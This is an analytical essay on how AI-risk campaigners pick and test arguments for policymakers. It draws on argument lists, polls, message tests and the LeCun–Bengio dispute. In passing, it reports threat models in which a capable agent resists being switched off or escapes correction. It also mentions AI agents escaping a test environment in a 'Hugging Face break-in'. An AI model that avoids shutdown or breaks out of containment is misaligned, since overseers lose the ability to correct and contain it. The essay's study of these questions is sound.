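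The other doubtful assumption is that the arguments are independent. Several arguments about loss of control assume that machines will become far more capable than they are now. If an opponent persuades the legislator that they won't, all of those arguments fail, and if she accepts that they will, most of them become more convincing. In the extreme case where all ten arguments succeed or fail together, the list has the same chances as a single argument, 90% of surviving attack and 30% of convincing the legislator. Real arguments partly overlap, so long lists are less risky and less useful than the simple calculations suggest.

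Cutting a list of arguments to three is easier than cutting steps from a single argument. The case for loss of control described earlier has six steps, and a listener has to accept all of them. If she has a 90% chance of accepting each, independently, she has a 53% chance of accepting all six. A campaigner can't improve these odds by leaving out the step about agents or the one about switching them off, because the conclusion would no longer follow. He can explain each step better, start from something she already accepts, or use a different argument with fewer steps.

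### What she can repeat

A legislator who is persuaded still has to persuade others, or at least explain her position. García Martínez found that parliamentarians want to be able to describe the issue to colleagues and constituents, and says that they can't defend their support for a campaign by calling it "a compelling pitch from nice people". In her experience, dense arguments can persuade members during a meeting but be forgotten soon afterwards, and a member who can't easily recall the message becomes reluctant to speak about it. This is a campaigner's judgment rather than a measurement, but she had many chances to check it.

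When policymakers hear a long list of arguments, they may forget the strongest ones. If a legislator hears ten arguments and a week later remembers three at random, there is a 30% chance that the strongest is among them and a 1 in 120 chance that they are the best three. In practice, people tend to remember vivid or emphatic arguments, which may not be the strongest. If she remembers only an odd remark about robots, she may repeat it to a journalist, which could hurt the campaign.

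Time also limits how many arguments a briefing can cover well. If García Martínez left no time for questions in one of her 45-minute briefings, she could give ten arguments at most four and a half minutes each, or three arguments fifteen. She finds that even a helpful comparison can take more time than it is worth, because the conversation may drift into how engineers test bridges and never return to AI.

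Her own examples of memorable points are short sentences such as "AI is grown, not built", each with a plain explanation behind it. Members need the explanation because a colleague will next ask what the sentence means and why it is worrying. A member who has only the slogan can't answer, but a single reason and a single piece of evidence are enough for at least one more exchange.

An argument can be easy to repeat without being right. LeCun's remark about Einstein is very easy to repeat, but it doesn't answer Bengio's main point. Sceptics have an advantage if they can state their case as "engineers have always fixed this sort of thing" and the reply takes several minutes. Advocates on either side can make an argument more memorable by shortening it, but if they cut too much, they change its meaning.

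### Forty-three points or one page

Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022) is the best-known long list in this field. It gives 43 numbered reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone, and is written for readers who already know the vocabulary of AI safety. Yudkowsky explained that people have different ideas about why the danger might be survivable and want different points answered first. The length suits specialists, because they can go straight to their own objections and skip the rest.

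Specialists are also less likely to reject the whole list when one item fails. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky with a list of points he agreed with and a longer list of points he disputed. Both men evidently thought the items could be judged separately, in which case one failed argument would probably do little to weaken the overall case.

Almost everything that makes the list useful to Christiano is a reason not to give it to a minister. She can't tell which of the 43 points the conclusion depends on and which answer proposals she has never heard of. If an adviser tells her that number 17 is wrong, she can't tell whether the others still hold. The number of points might impress her, as it did Petty and Cacioppo's uninvolved students, but that would be a poor reason to change a law, and the impression probably wouldn't last past the next meeting.

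A one-page case for a policymaker might state the conclusion, give two or three reasons with the evidence for each, and end with a specific request. It should also mention the best objection. She will hear it anyway, and she can't weigh the case fairly if the writer hides the main reason to doubt it. The writer can leave out minor reasons to worry without misleading her, because the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

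The minister can get the page while the aide gets a technical annex with the full argument, the sources and replies to common objections. Yudkowsky and Soares later did something similar for general readers, putting the main argument in their book and answers to further objections in an online supplement. The large red type for the side effects worked in roughly the same way, since it made the serious ones stand out while keeping the minor ones available.

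An advocate who limits a page to two or three arguments still has to choose which ones. In the persuasion experiments, a "strong" argument usually means one that test audiences responded to well, and a false claim can meet that standard. To inform a minister as well as persuade her, the advocate has to identify the sound arguments first, then choose the ones she will find convincing.

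## Choosing the arguments

In 2022 the AI Safety Arguments Competition offered $20,000 in prizes for short arguments that AI risk is real and important. The organisers wanted to reach policymakers, technology executives and machine-learning researchers, and asked for paragraphs or for "one-liners" of no more than 25 words. They said they would judge entries on effectiveness and soundness, and they ruled out misleading ones.

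Entrants submitted more than 800 arguments, many taken from earlier writing. According to the Center for AI Safety, 29 volunteers made a first selection, staff reviewed it and checked the facts, and about 80 arguments won a share of the prize money. One entry quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The quote is a short explanation of why a machine with almost any goal would avoid being switched off. Another, addressed to policymakers, compared controlling advanced AI to writing a law to restrain a giant company that has the resources to get around it.

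A campaigner can't easily tell which of the winners to use. When a reader asked for a ranking, the organisers replied that they lacked the data for one and doubted that an objective order exists, because so much depends on the audience and the point at issue. They had planned to test the arguments on each of their three audiences, but the published results contain no mention of such tests. The collection therefore shows what people who already worry about AI find convincing, but provides little evidence of what would convince policymakers.

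### How 570 Americans reacted

Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, broke the case down further, into ten arguments written as numbered premises with a few counterarguments under each. Three of the arguments are about machines outperforming people, whether as agents with goals of their own, as a "second species", or as better decision-makers to whom we gradually hand over our choices. Three more are that AI could speed events up until nobody can steer them, give some people the power to impose a future the rest would hate, or help people invent and spread dangerous technologies. The last four are about the opacity of AI systems, competition, the size of AI's effects, and expert opinion.

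The two then tested the arguments on about 570 Americans in four small polls, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered", read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave a second estimate. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the September 2024 write-up, calls the exercise "small and scrappy" and says that nobody checked it carefully for errors.

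When the counterarguments appeared below the argument, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. Many of those who lowered it also said they found the argument fairly compelling. With only 40 people, the result should be treated with caution, but if people were equally likely to move either way, a split that lopsided would turn up about once in 80 tries.

Without the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly instead. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from 24%. If all 500 people answered, about 100 raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 15. So a single written argument for AI risk, shown without a reply, had a very small effect and possibly none.

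The answer format affected people's estimates about as much as the argument did. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider, and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those with buttons gave much lower estimates before reading any argument, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem reasonable. Those with sliders changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place. Some of the changes that look like persuasion in polls of this kind must therefore come from people failing to reproduce their earlier answer.

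One of the texts was a dummy that claimed to argue that AI might threaten humanity but said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was the third worst at raising people's estimates, but it got the third highest rating for being "compelling". A reader who commented on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* sensibly suggested that people rated it highly because it is a good argument about music. Whatever the reason, a campaigner learns very little by asking an audience whether they found an argument compelling.

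The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes going out of control: people misusing new power, dangerous inventions, and the speed of change. Arguments about hostile or indifferent machines came next. Those about opacity, competition and large effects ranked near the bottom, and the argument from expert opinion came last. But only about 45 people read each argument, of whom perhaps nine raised their estimates and seven lowered them, so a second poll could easily produce a different order.

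Expert opinion probably came last because the text gave the experts' estimate of the chance of human extinction as around 5%, while readers had started with a mean estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. Anyone who trusted the experts would have lowered their estimate. The same figure might well raise the estimate of a minister who began near zero. García Martínez opens her briefings with expert warnings and thinks they work. Her view is consistent with the poll, because she names the experts and quotes no percentage.

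Most campaigners are not seeking a higher probability estimate either. A minister could leave a meeting with the same estimate but newly willing to pay for safety testing, and these polls would have recorded no effect.

### Five tests

An advocate can't try every argument on 500 ministers, but can put five questions to each argument before a meeting.

Advocates shouldn't use an argument they think is weak, even if audiences respond well to it. One entrant in the 2022 competition suggested telling politicians that they currently have to trust others blindly with the most important technology of all time, and added in brackets that this was "not a strong argument, but maybe a good way to argue". There is also a practical reason to avoid such arguments, since an aide can usually tell by the second question whether the speaker has thought about the answer.

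One test of an argument is whether a layperson can check its premises. The best premises are ones a staffer can look up in an afternoon, such as the claim that aviation law requires certification. A premise that LeCun and Bengio would both accept is nearly as good, because the legislator doesn't need to check what neither side disputes. An argument whose main step depends on a narrow technical dispute fails this test even if it is correct.

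The only way to find out whether an argument withstands a hostile expert is to ask one. A reader of the ten arguments complained to AI Impacts that its counterarguments were "consistently bad", as if nobody had talked to good critics. Little published research can replace that conversation. Field noted in 2025 that data was lacking on which safety arguments experts find most plausible.

The listener should be able to repeat the argument. An advocate can test this by explaining it to a friend in another field and asking the friend to explain it back the next day. If the friend remembers a slogan but not the reason for it, the argument needs more work.

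One test of an argument is whether it leads to an action. The argument from large effects is that AI will change the world enormously and that enormous changes bring enormous risks. This may be true, but the same reasoning would have applied to electricity, and a minister who accepts it still does not know what to do.

None of the five tests shows that an argument is true. The first three make a false argument less likely to pass, but the last two would favour a catchy, convenient falsehood as readily as a truth.

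### Five candidates

Campaigners who warn of catastrophic risk tend to use versions of the same five arguments with policymakers. The table splits each argument into premises and marks those that depend on whether LeCun or Bengio is right about how soon machines will match people and whether people will stay in control of them.

| Argument | Premise | Does it depend on the dispute? |
|---|---|---|
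| Grown, not built | Engineers set up the training and do not write the behaviour | No |
| | They cannot fully explain or predict what the trained system does | No, for today's systems |
| | A powerful system that nobody fully understands could cause a catastrophe | Yes |
| Other industries | Makers of aircraft and medicines must show safety before they sell | No |
| | Advanced AI is hazardous enough to be treated the same way | Partly: yes for loss of control, no for cyberattacks |
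| | Developers have some way of showing that a system is safe | Partly |
| Agents | Companies are building systems that pursue goals on their own | No |
| | These may soon exceed people at most tasks | Yes, because of "soon" |
| | Nobody can reliably limit them to goals we would accept | Yes |
| | People could not correct a very capable agent that went wrong | Yes |
| Builders' warnings | Heads of AI companies and leading scientists have warned of extinction | No |
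| | They mean it | No |
| | They are in a position to know | Yes |
| Competition | Safety work costs time and money | No |
| | A company that does more of it than its rivals can fall behind | No |
| | Customers and courts do not punish neglect enough to make up for this | No |
| | The neglect could end in catastrophe | Yes |

All five arguments need at least one disputed premise to show that AI could cause a catastrophe. The undisputed premises alone support a milder conclusion, that a few companies are racing to build powerful systems they can't fully explain, without the outside checks that are normal elsewhere. That may be enough to justify testing and inspection, but it isn't enough to justify a ban.

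### "Grown, not built"

People who build AI systems make this argument themselves. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, because the developer controls the conditions but can't predict the exact structure that results. He credits the comparison to his co-founder Chris Olah. Nguyen, writing from Google DeepMind in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes progress through "alchemical" experimentation that ran ahead of the science. Academics agree that theory is lacking. Poggio (2026) writes in *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning* that "we still lack a fundamental understanding of why" deep learning works so well.

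The slogan "grown, not made" exaggerates somewhat. As Trott points out in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, developers know what they train a language model to do, how training adjusts its internal numbers, and what each of those numbers is in the finished model. They often don't know why the model picked up abilities that nobody trained it for, or which numbers produce which behaviour. Trott imagines a machine of cogs and levers whose makers adjust it until it gives off the right exhaust fumes, and who then find that it has also learned to drive. An advocate facing a well-informed aide would do better to explain what developers do and don't know than to repeat the slogan.

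A sceptic will say that ignorance of a mechanism isn't evidence of danger. Doctors used anaesthetics for generations without knowing how they worked, and farmers improved crops long before anyone knew about genes. Researchers are also learning more about how models work. Amodei reports that his company found more than 30 million recognisable concepts inside one model, though he thinks even a small model may contain a billion. In one exercise, a team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some using tools for examining the model's internals.

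We trust anaesthetics, though nobody can fully explain how they work, because doctors tried them on a great many patients, one at a time, and recorded what happened. When nobody can explain a product, trust in it has to rest on testing alone. AI's opacity therefore makes a developer's own assurance worth less and strengthens the case for independent tests, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous.

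LeCun might add that his own designs, such as JEPA, will be easier to control. But *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) makes clear that JEPA is also a trained neural network, and that it learns which details of the world to keep and which to discard. Engineers therefore won't write its model of the world, even if they can write its guardrails by hand.

### "Other industries have to show safety first"

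García Martínez presents this argument almost as a syllogism: AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors, those sectors have to meet strict safety standards, and therefore AI should too. She says an opponent has to attack either the comparison or the standards. Few legislators want to argue that drug trials are unnecessary, so opponents nearly always attack the comparison.

The obvious objection to this argument is that it assumes advanced AI is a high-risk technology, which is what LeCun and Bengio disagree about. A sceptic can also say that a duty to prove safety amounts to a ban if no accepted proof exists. When Amodei discussed laws that would make companies inspect the insides of their models, he wrote that it wasn't clear what such a law should require. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices.

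An advocate can reply to both objections by asking for less. Cyberattacks are hazardous enough to justify some checks, whoever is right about extinction. The checks can begin with what developers can already show, such as whether they can contain a model during tests, whether outsiders have examined it, and whether they report accidents. LeCun's complaint that OpenAI's sandboxes leaked is about engineering standards, which a government can set without deciding whether AI systems will ever have desires.

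The reply weakens the comparison with medicines. A drug company has to show that its drug is safe, not merely that it ran some tests, so the more modest the checks, the less the comparison applies.

### "They are building agents that may soon exceed us"

This argument comes closest to what Bengio fears, and it is the only one of the five that explains how people might lose control. It is also the easiest to attack, because three of its four premises are disputed.

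LeCun accepts part of this argument, since he too expects machines to match people one day and is trying to build them. At a conference in June 2026, he said that his company's systems would anticipate the results of their own actions and plan, "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). He disputes that such machines will arrive soon and that they would escape control. Amodei wrote in 2025 that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027, while LeCun told the same conference that it wouldn't happen in 2027. By the end of that year, legislators should have some idea whose forecast was closer.

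On control, the sceptic can repeat Mitchell's point that a capable machine would understand what people want, though Bengio replies that it might still not obey. The sceptic can also cite AI Impacts, which points out that companies have their own goals and abilities beyond any one person's, and they haven't taken over. Even Amodei admits that the case for power-seeking machines rests partly on "vague theoretical arguments", which some people find compelling and others laughable, and he sympathises with both.

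Companies, however, consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents and stop working at night. Even so, governments needed a great deal of law to restrain companies. An advocate can also drop the word "soon". If both LeCun and Bengio expect human-level machines eventually, the advocate can reasonably ask what we should have ready by then. This version is easier to defend, but a minister can postpone acting on it until after the next election.

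### "The builders themselves warn of extinction"

García Martínez begins by handing the legislator the 2023 statement. She lets the legislator read the signatures and explains that they include people who run the leading companies. Anyone can confirm in a few minutes that these people signed, so the first premise is the easiest in the table to check. If she began by asserting that AI could cause extinction, the legislator would ask why anyone should believe a stranger from a campaign group.

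The usual objection to AI companies' warnings is that they are advertising, and that strict rules would hurt small competitors more than large ones. LeCun's criticism in 2025 was more personal. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* quotes him as saying that Amodei, who warns about AGI while continuing to work on it, was either "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or had a huge superiority complex. Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* reports similar charges from Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, and from a leaked memo attributed to OpenAI's chief revenue officer. Both executives have commercial reasons to make these charges.

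García Martínez answers that many of the warnings come from people who lose something by giving them. Hinton left Google to speak freely, and some employees of AI companies were willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars. LeCun seems to have changed his mind about whether the people giving the warnings are sincere. In the October 2026 interview, he called Amodei "completely deluded" (Constantin 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*) but also honest (Perfil, *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*). A person can sincerely fear a technology and still build it if he thinks that others will build it anyway and do it worse.

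Sincerity doesn't make the builders right, though. When Amodei predicted that AI would destroy many jobs, LeCun told people not to listen to Amodei, Altman, Bengio, Hinton or himself about this, and to "listen to economists who have spent their career studying this". He has a point, and it applies beyond jobs, because knowing how to train a neural network may not qualify anyone to predict what it will do to civilisation. There are no experienced specialists in extinction to consult instead, so the builders' opinion deserves some weight, but so does LeCun's, for the same reason. A briefing that shows the signatures is incomplete if it doesn't mention him.

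### "Competition makes them cut corners"

Policymakers can accept the argument about competitive pressure without taking a view on machine intelligence. If safety tests take three months, a company that runs them falls three months behind a rival that doesn't, even when the people in charge of both would prefer to be careful. One entry in the 2022 competition illustrated this pressure with Starsky Robotics, a maker of driverless trucks that closed in 2020. Its founder wrote afterwards that investors had shown little interest in the company's safety work and had preferred rivals with new features, such as automatic lane changes. His account calls for some caution because he was explaining his own company's failure.

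Competition can also encourage safety. Airlines have a commercial reason to avoid crashes, and a company whose AI ruins a customer's business will lose customers. Amodei hopes to profit from this. He announced that Anthropic would try to use its research on how models work internally to win clients in industries that need explanations, and he invited competitors to stop him by doing more such research. An economist might add that a cartel would want a common rule for all firms, and LeCun's main fear is that a few companies will end up controlling AI.

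The reply is that customers punish harms they notice and suffer, but have much less reason to punish a small chance of a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. That is why governments don't leave the prevention of chemical spills to the market. OpenAI released Astra after testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe, which is at least consistent with the argument, though nobody outside the company knows how much competition influenced the decision. The cartel objection should influence how a legislator writes the rule. For example, the rule could apply only to the few companies with the largest systems.

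### Three arguments for a sceptical finance minister

Suppose an advocate has half an hour with a finance minister who sees AI mainly as a source of growth and has read LeCun's interviews with approval. The advocate wants her to pay for a public body to test the most powerful systems, and to support a law giving that body access to them. He believes all five arguments, so they all pass the first test. The table scores them on the other four tests, from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). The scores are illustrative judgments about one imaginary listener and one request, and are not based on a survey.

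| Argument | She can check it | It withstands a hostile expert | She can repeat it | It leads to the request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grown, not built | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 14 |
| Other industries | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| Agents | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Builders' warnings | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 14 |
| Competition | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The comparison with other industries and the argument from competition score highest. Two others tie for third place, and the choice between them depends on the weights. "Grown, not built" wins by 18 to 16 if the advocate counts resistance to a hostile expert twice, while the builders' warnings win by 19 to 17 if he counts ease of checking twice. Resistance to a hostile expert matters more for this minister because she already listens to one. She also spends her working life with people who talk up their companies before selling shares, so she will quickly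 think of dismissing the builders' warnings as hype.

The three arguments also support each other, which the totals don't show. AI developers can't fully explain their systems and are under pressure to hurry, so neither their assurances nor their good intentions are enough. Other industries have dealt with both problems by letting outsiders check their work. If the policymaker rejects one of these steps, the other two still give her some reason to pay for a testing body, whereas an argument about agents would lose most of its force if she decided that LeCun was right about guardrails.

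Banks may be a better comparison for her than bridges and medicines. She knows that governments test whether banks could survive a crisis, because a bank's collapse hurts people who never chose to lend to it, and because a careful bank can lose business to a reckless one. The comparison covers two of the three arguments in terms she uses every week, but she may spend the whole half hour discussing banks.

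She can even accept LeCun's account of the Hugging Face break-in and still agree to the request. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that OpenAI's management was responsible for the break-in, not a group of agents. Perfil points out that LeCun makes the same diagnosis but concludes that there is nothing to fear, while Bessent concludes that companies must answer for what happens. The agents escaped from a test environment, so a law that covered only products on sale would have missed them. The request should include inspection of how companies contain their models during tests.

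None of these three arguments is about extinction, but the advocate wants the testing body mainly because he fears a catastrophe. It would be dishonest to hide this by talking only about inspections and banks. He could begin by saying, in two sentences, that some of the scientists who invented this technology think it could escape human control, while others, including LeCun, think that is close to impossible, and that the request is worth granting in either case, though worth much more if the first group is right. She may well ask what it is worth if the second group is right, and the advocate should have an answer based on break-ins and other ordinary failures.

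The choice of arguments depends on the listener. A backbencher who has never heard that serious people worry about AI might need to hear the warnings from AI's builders first, to understand why the meeting is happening. A science committee member with a whole afternoon could hear the argument about agents in full.

Sceptics can use the same tests on their own case. The remark about Einstein and the comparison with aeroplanes are easy to repeat, but a hostile expert can readily answer both. An advocate for LeCun's side should probably lead instead with the claim that heavy rules would protect the largest companies from small competitors. A finance minister can compare this claim with other industries, Bengio shares the fear of concentrated power behind it, and it leads to a definite request, such as an exemption for small developers and for open research.

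### Selecting arguments because they work

Soon after the organisers announced the 2022 competition, a reader objected that it sounded "epistemically absolutely awful" because they were paying for convincing arguments rather than true ones, paying only one side, and asking for one-liners. The forum's moderators took the announcement off the front page, which they reserve for writing meant to explain rather than persuade. The reader conceded that the competition might still be worth holding, but he wanted people who did this sort of thing to face mild disapproval, so that nobody would do it lightly.

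The organisers replied that they wanted sound arguments that were also effective, and would reject misleading ones. They didn't think good reasoning required equal prizes for both sides, and said they would worry more if misleading claims went unchallenged. Others proposed giving half the money to arguments against AI risk, or to refutations of the entries. One reader thought this proposal was self-defeating, since the organisers would be paying for better propaganda against themselves. Another said that every political movement hires people to write slogans, and someone replied that the same excuse would justify anything movements commonly do.

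The organisers are right that choosing among sound arguments is fine in principle. A teacher who knows six proofs of a theorem gives the class the one they will follow. But winning a competition doesn't make an argument better evidence. If 800 people try to write a convincing line and judges keep the best 80, those 80 will be convincing whether or not AI is dangerous. A minister should therefore give almost no weight to how persuasive a winning line sounds and look only at its premises.

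Checking facts doesn't catch everything either, because a true claim can still mislead. One entrant proposed telling policymakers that most AI experts think AI is much more likely than climate change to wipe out humanity. Another reader doubted this, and the entrant traced the claim to a journalist's article whose own source was unclear. Even if the claim is correct, it would give most listeners the wrong idea. Analysts mostly think that climate change, however terrible, is unlikely to kill everyone, so the risk from AI could be higher and still be very low.

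A common defence of one-sided advocacy, that the other side will have its turn, works at a hearing where LeCun and Bengio both speak. It works less well in a private meeting, where the minister may never hear a reply, or may hear one months later from someone equally selective. For this reason, a lawyer in England or the United States who asks a judge for an order while the other side is absent must disclose important facts that count against the client. An advocate alone with a minister is in much the same position, whether he comes from a campaign group or a technology firm.

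This suggests that an advocate may choose the arguments most likely to persuade a listener, as long as he believes them and leaves out nothing that he expects would legitimately change her decision. He may omit his weaker reasons, but omitting that LeCun disagrees, or that most researchers never answered the survey he is quoting, is deception, even if everything he says is true.

The word "properly" is needed because of the AI Impacts polls. Adding counterarguments made people less worried about AI, though at least one reader thought those counterarguments were poor. People may have been reacting to the mere presence of an objection. If so, neither an advocate nor a skeptic such as LeCun has a duty to recite every bad argument from the other side. A reader of the polls suggested following each counterargument with a response, so that people could judge the exchange rather than just notice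 the disagreement. The polls didn't try this, but a fair one-page case would answer the strongest objection to it in this way.

An advocate is a poor judge of which objections are bad, so he shouldn't decide alone. Before the meeting, he can show the page to an informed sceptic, ask which omission matters most, and add it. One of the suggestions made in 2022 would help him check the result. He can ask listeners afterwards to state the view they have just heard, and see whether someone who holds it would recognise it. A minister who can accurately explain what Bengio fears and why LeCun doesn't share that fear has learned something from the meeting, even if she refuses the money.

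## Extinction or nearer harms: what message tests find

An advocate who fears extinction but talks to a finance minister about AI's risks to banks assumes that the minister will find nearer dangers more persuasive. Campaigners check such assumptions with message tests, experiments or focus groups that compare how audiences respond to different wordings or themes. The main tests on AI risk all used members of the public, mostly Americans, and several came from groups that want stricter rules.

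### Jobs and children win, extinction loses

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report the clearest result in favour of messages about nearer dangers. They work for the communications agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

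The researchers wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. In this method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), a message scores well if people choose it as the most compelling much more often than as the least compelling.

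Of the six themes, jobs scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second-last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked messages. But MaxDiff only ranks messages against each other, so one message in every set of four comes last even if all four would persuade. The test also had no comparison group that saw no messages, and it didn't require anyone to sign anything. Suppose 100 people compare a message about jobs with one about extinction. Eighty prefer the jobs message and do nothing. Twenty prefer the extinction message, and five of them write to their representative about extinction. MaxDiff would rank the jobs message higher, even though only people who preferred the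 extinction message acted.

The researchers' own focus groups give some reason to worry about this. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought retraining or protecting their position was their own responsibility.

The test also used only three messages per theme, a small sample of what one could say. Mental health did badly largely because of a single line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." People chose the other mental health messages as best about as often as they chose them as worst. Better messages about extinction might also have ranked higher, though probably not as high as those about jobs. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which can also kill millions, did noticeably better than those about extinction, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. So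 the test doesn't show that the public rejects every message about catastrophe.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They admit that nobody has shown these mechanisms at work in messages about AI.

### What raises people's estimate of the risk

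Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, ran an experiment that did have a control group, with funding from Lightspeed Grants, which supports work on existential risk. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article saying that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misused it or because it got out of control. One version emphasized the danger, one emphasized promising work to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope. The control group read none of them.

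The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk "extremely high", the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people compared with about six. The frightening article also produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development, even though readers found it less credible than the others.

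Support for a federal agency to regulate AI followed a different pattern. All three articles raised it. The hopeful article had the highest average, apparently because its readers were more likely to think regulation would work, but the differences among the three articles were small enough to be due to chance. In the automatic summary attached to the student's post, this weak result became the general claim that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation".

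She warned readers that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter added that because she used only one article per tone, some other feature of the articles could have caused the differences. Her experiment is still better evidence than most on this question, because it compared several outcomes in the same people. It also counts against the simplest explanation of the MaxDiff result, which is that people disengage when they hear about extinction.

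*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the largest shift in opinion but has the weakest design. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the physicist Greg Kestin surveyed the audience before and after an event they held at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, Kestin raised objections in a 35-minute conversation with him, and the audience then asked questions.

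About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match both surveys for 89 of them. Of these, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

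This result may not apply to legislators, even though most of them are newcomers too, because the newcomers in the study had chosen to spend an evening on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and arrived rating the risk about as high as the rest of the audience did. The study had no control group, the second survey came straight after the event, and people may have wanted to please the speaker. That speaker, Soares, also co-authored the study, so a sceptic would want someone else to repeat it, ideally with a sceptic as the speaker.

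Test results depend as much on how researchers ask about change as on the message. In a pilot experiment, Noah Wilson gave people about three minutes of material on catastrophic risks, and 79% then said they had become more concerned. AI Impacts instead polled people for estimates before and after an argument, and found very little net change. The materials differed, but people who have just read a warning can easily say it affected them, so campaigners should trust before-and-after estimates more.

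### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The editors, like many researchers who study bias and misinformation, worried that focusing on extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this on 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group saw none.

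The headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause such a disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

There was one exception in the second experiment, with 3,000 people, where those who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses, this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, the same measure rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The fall in the second experiment was probably a fluke, but it is a reason not to treat the question as settled.

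In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones, which is a more cautious claim than the article's title makes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not settle how such discussion affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. This form of distraction is the one that should concern legislators, because people can worry about both kinds of risk at once, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them.

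### From data centres to catastrophe in four steps

The research firm Engagious looked for an order in which to present both kinds of danger. In July and August 2026 it held two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the best script began with current problems such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. It then moved to an emerging problem, the Hugging Face break-in, and then to future catastrophes, including AI that threatens people on its own. It ended with specific rules, such as government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch".

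The first round used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophe believable, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second round used the break-in instead. Most participants had never heard of it, and they began to find catastrophe plausible. An advocate might want to know a listener's politics before opening with warnings from people who build AI.

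Conservatives were also more willing to accept a specific rule than "more regulation", because they distrust bureaucracy. Some of the men worried that nothing would bind China, and most of those who did favoured a binding international agreement. Liberals liked the rules, but some doubted that anyone would enforce them properly.

Engagious doesn't give the number of participants or name a client. The second script also differed from the first in several ways. It admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Engagious also tested an optimistic script and found it full of weak arguments, but LeCun's supporters might have written a better one.

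The most useful finding for a policymaker is that participants in the first round supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. If that holds more widely, an advocate who wants only testing and incident reports may not need to win the argument about extinction.

### Why a message can win one test and lose another

The tests measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. A frightening article can raise a reader's estimate of the risk without increasing her support for a regulator more than a hopeful article would. Someone can also want a regulator but never think about AI risk when she votes.

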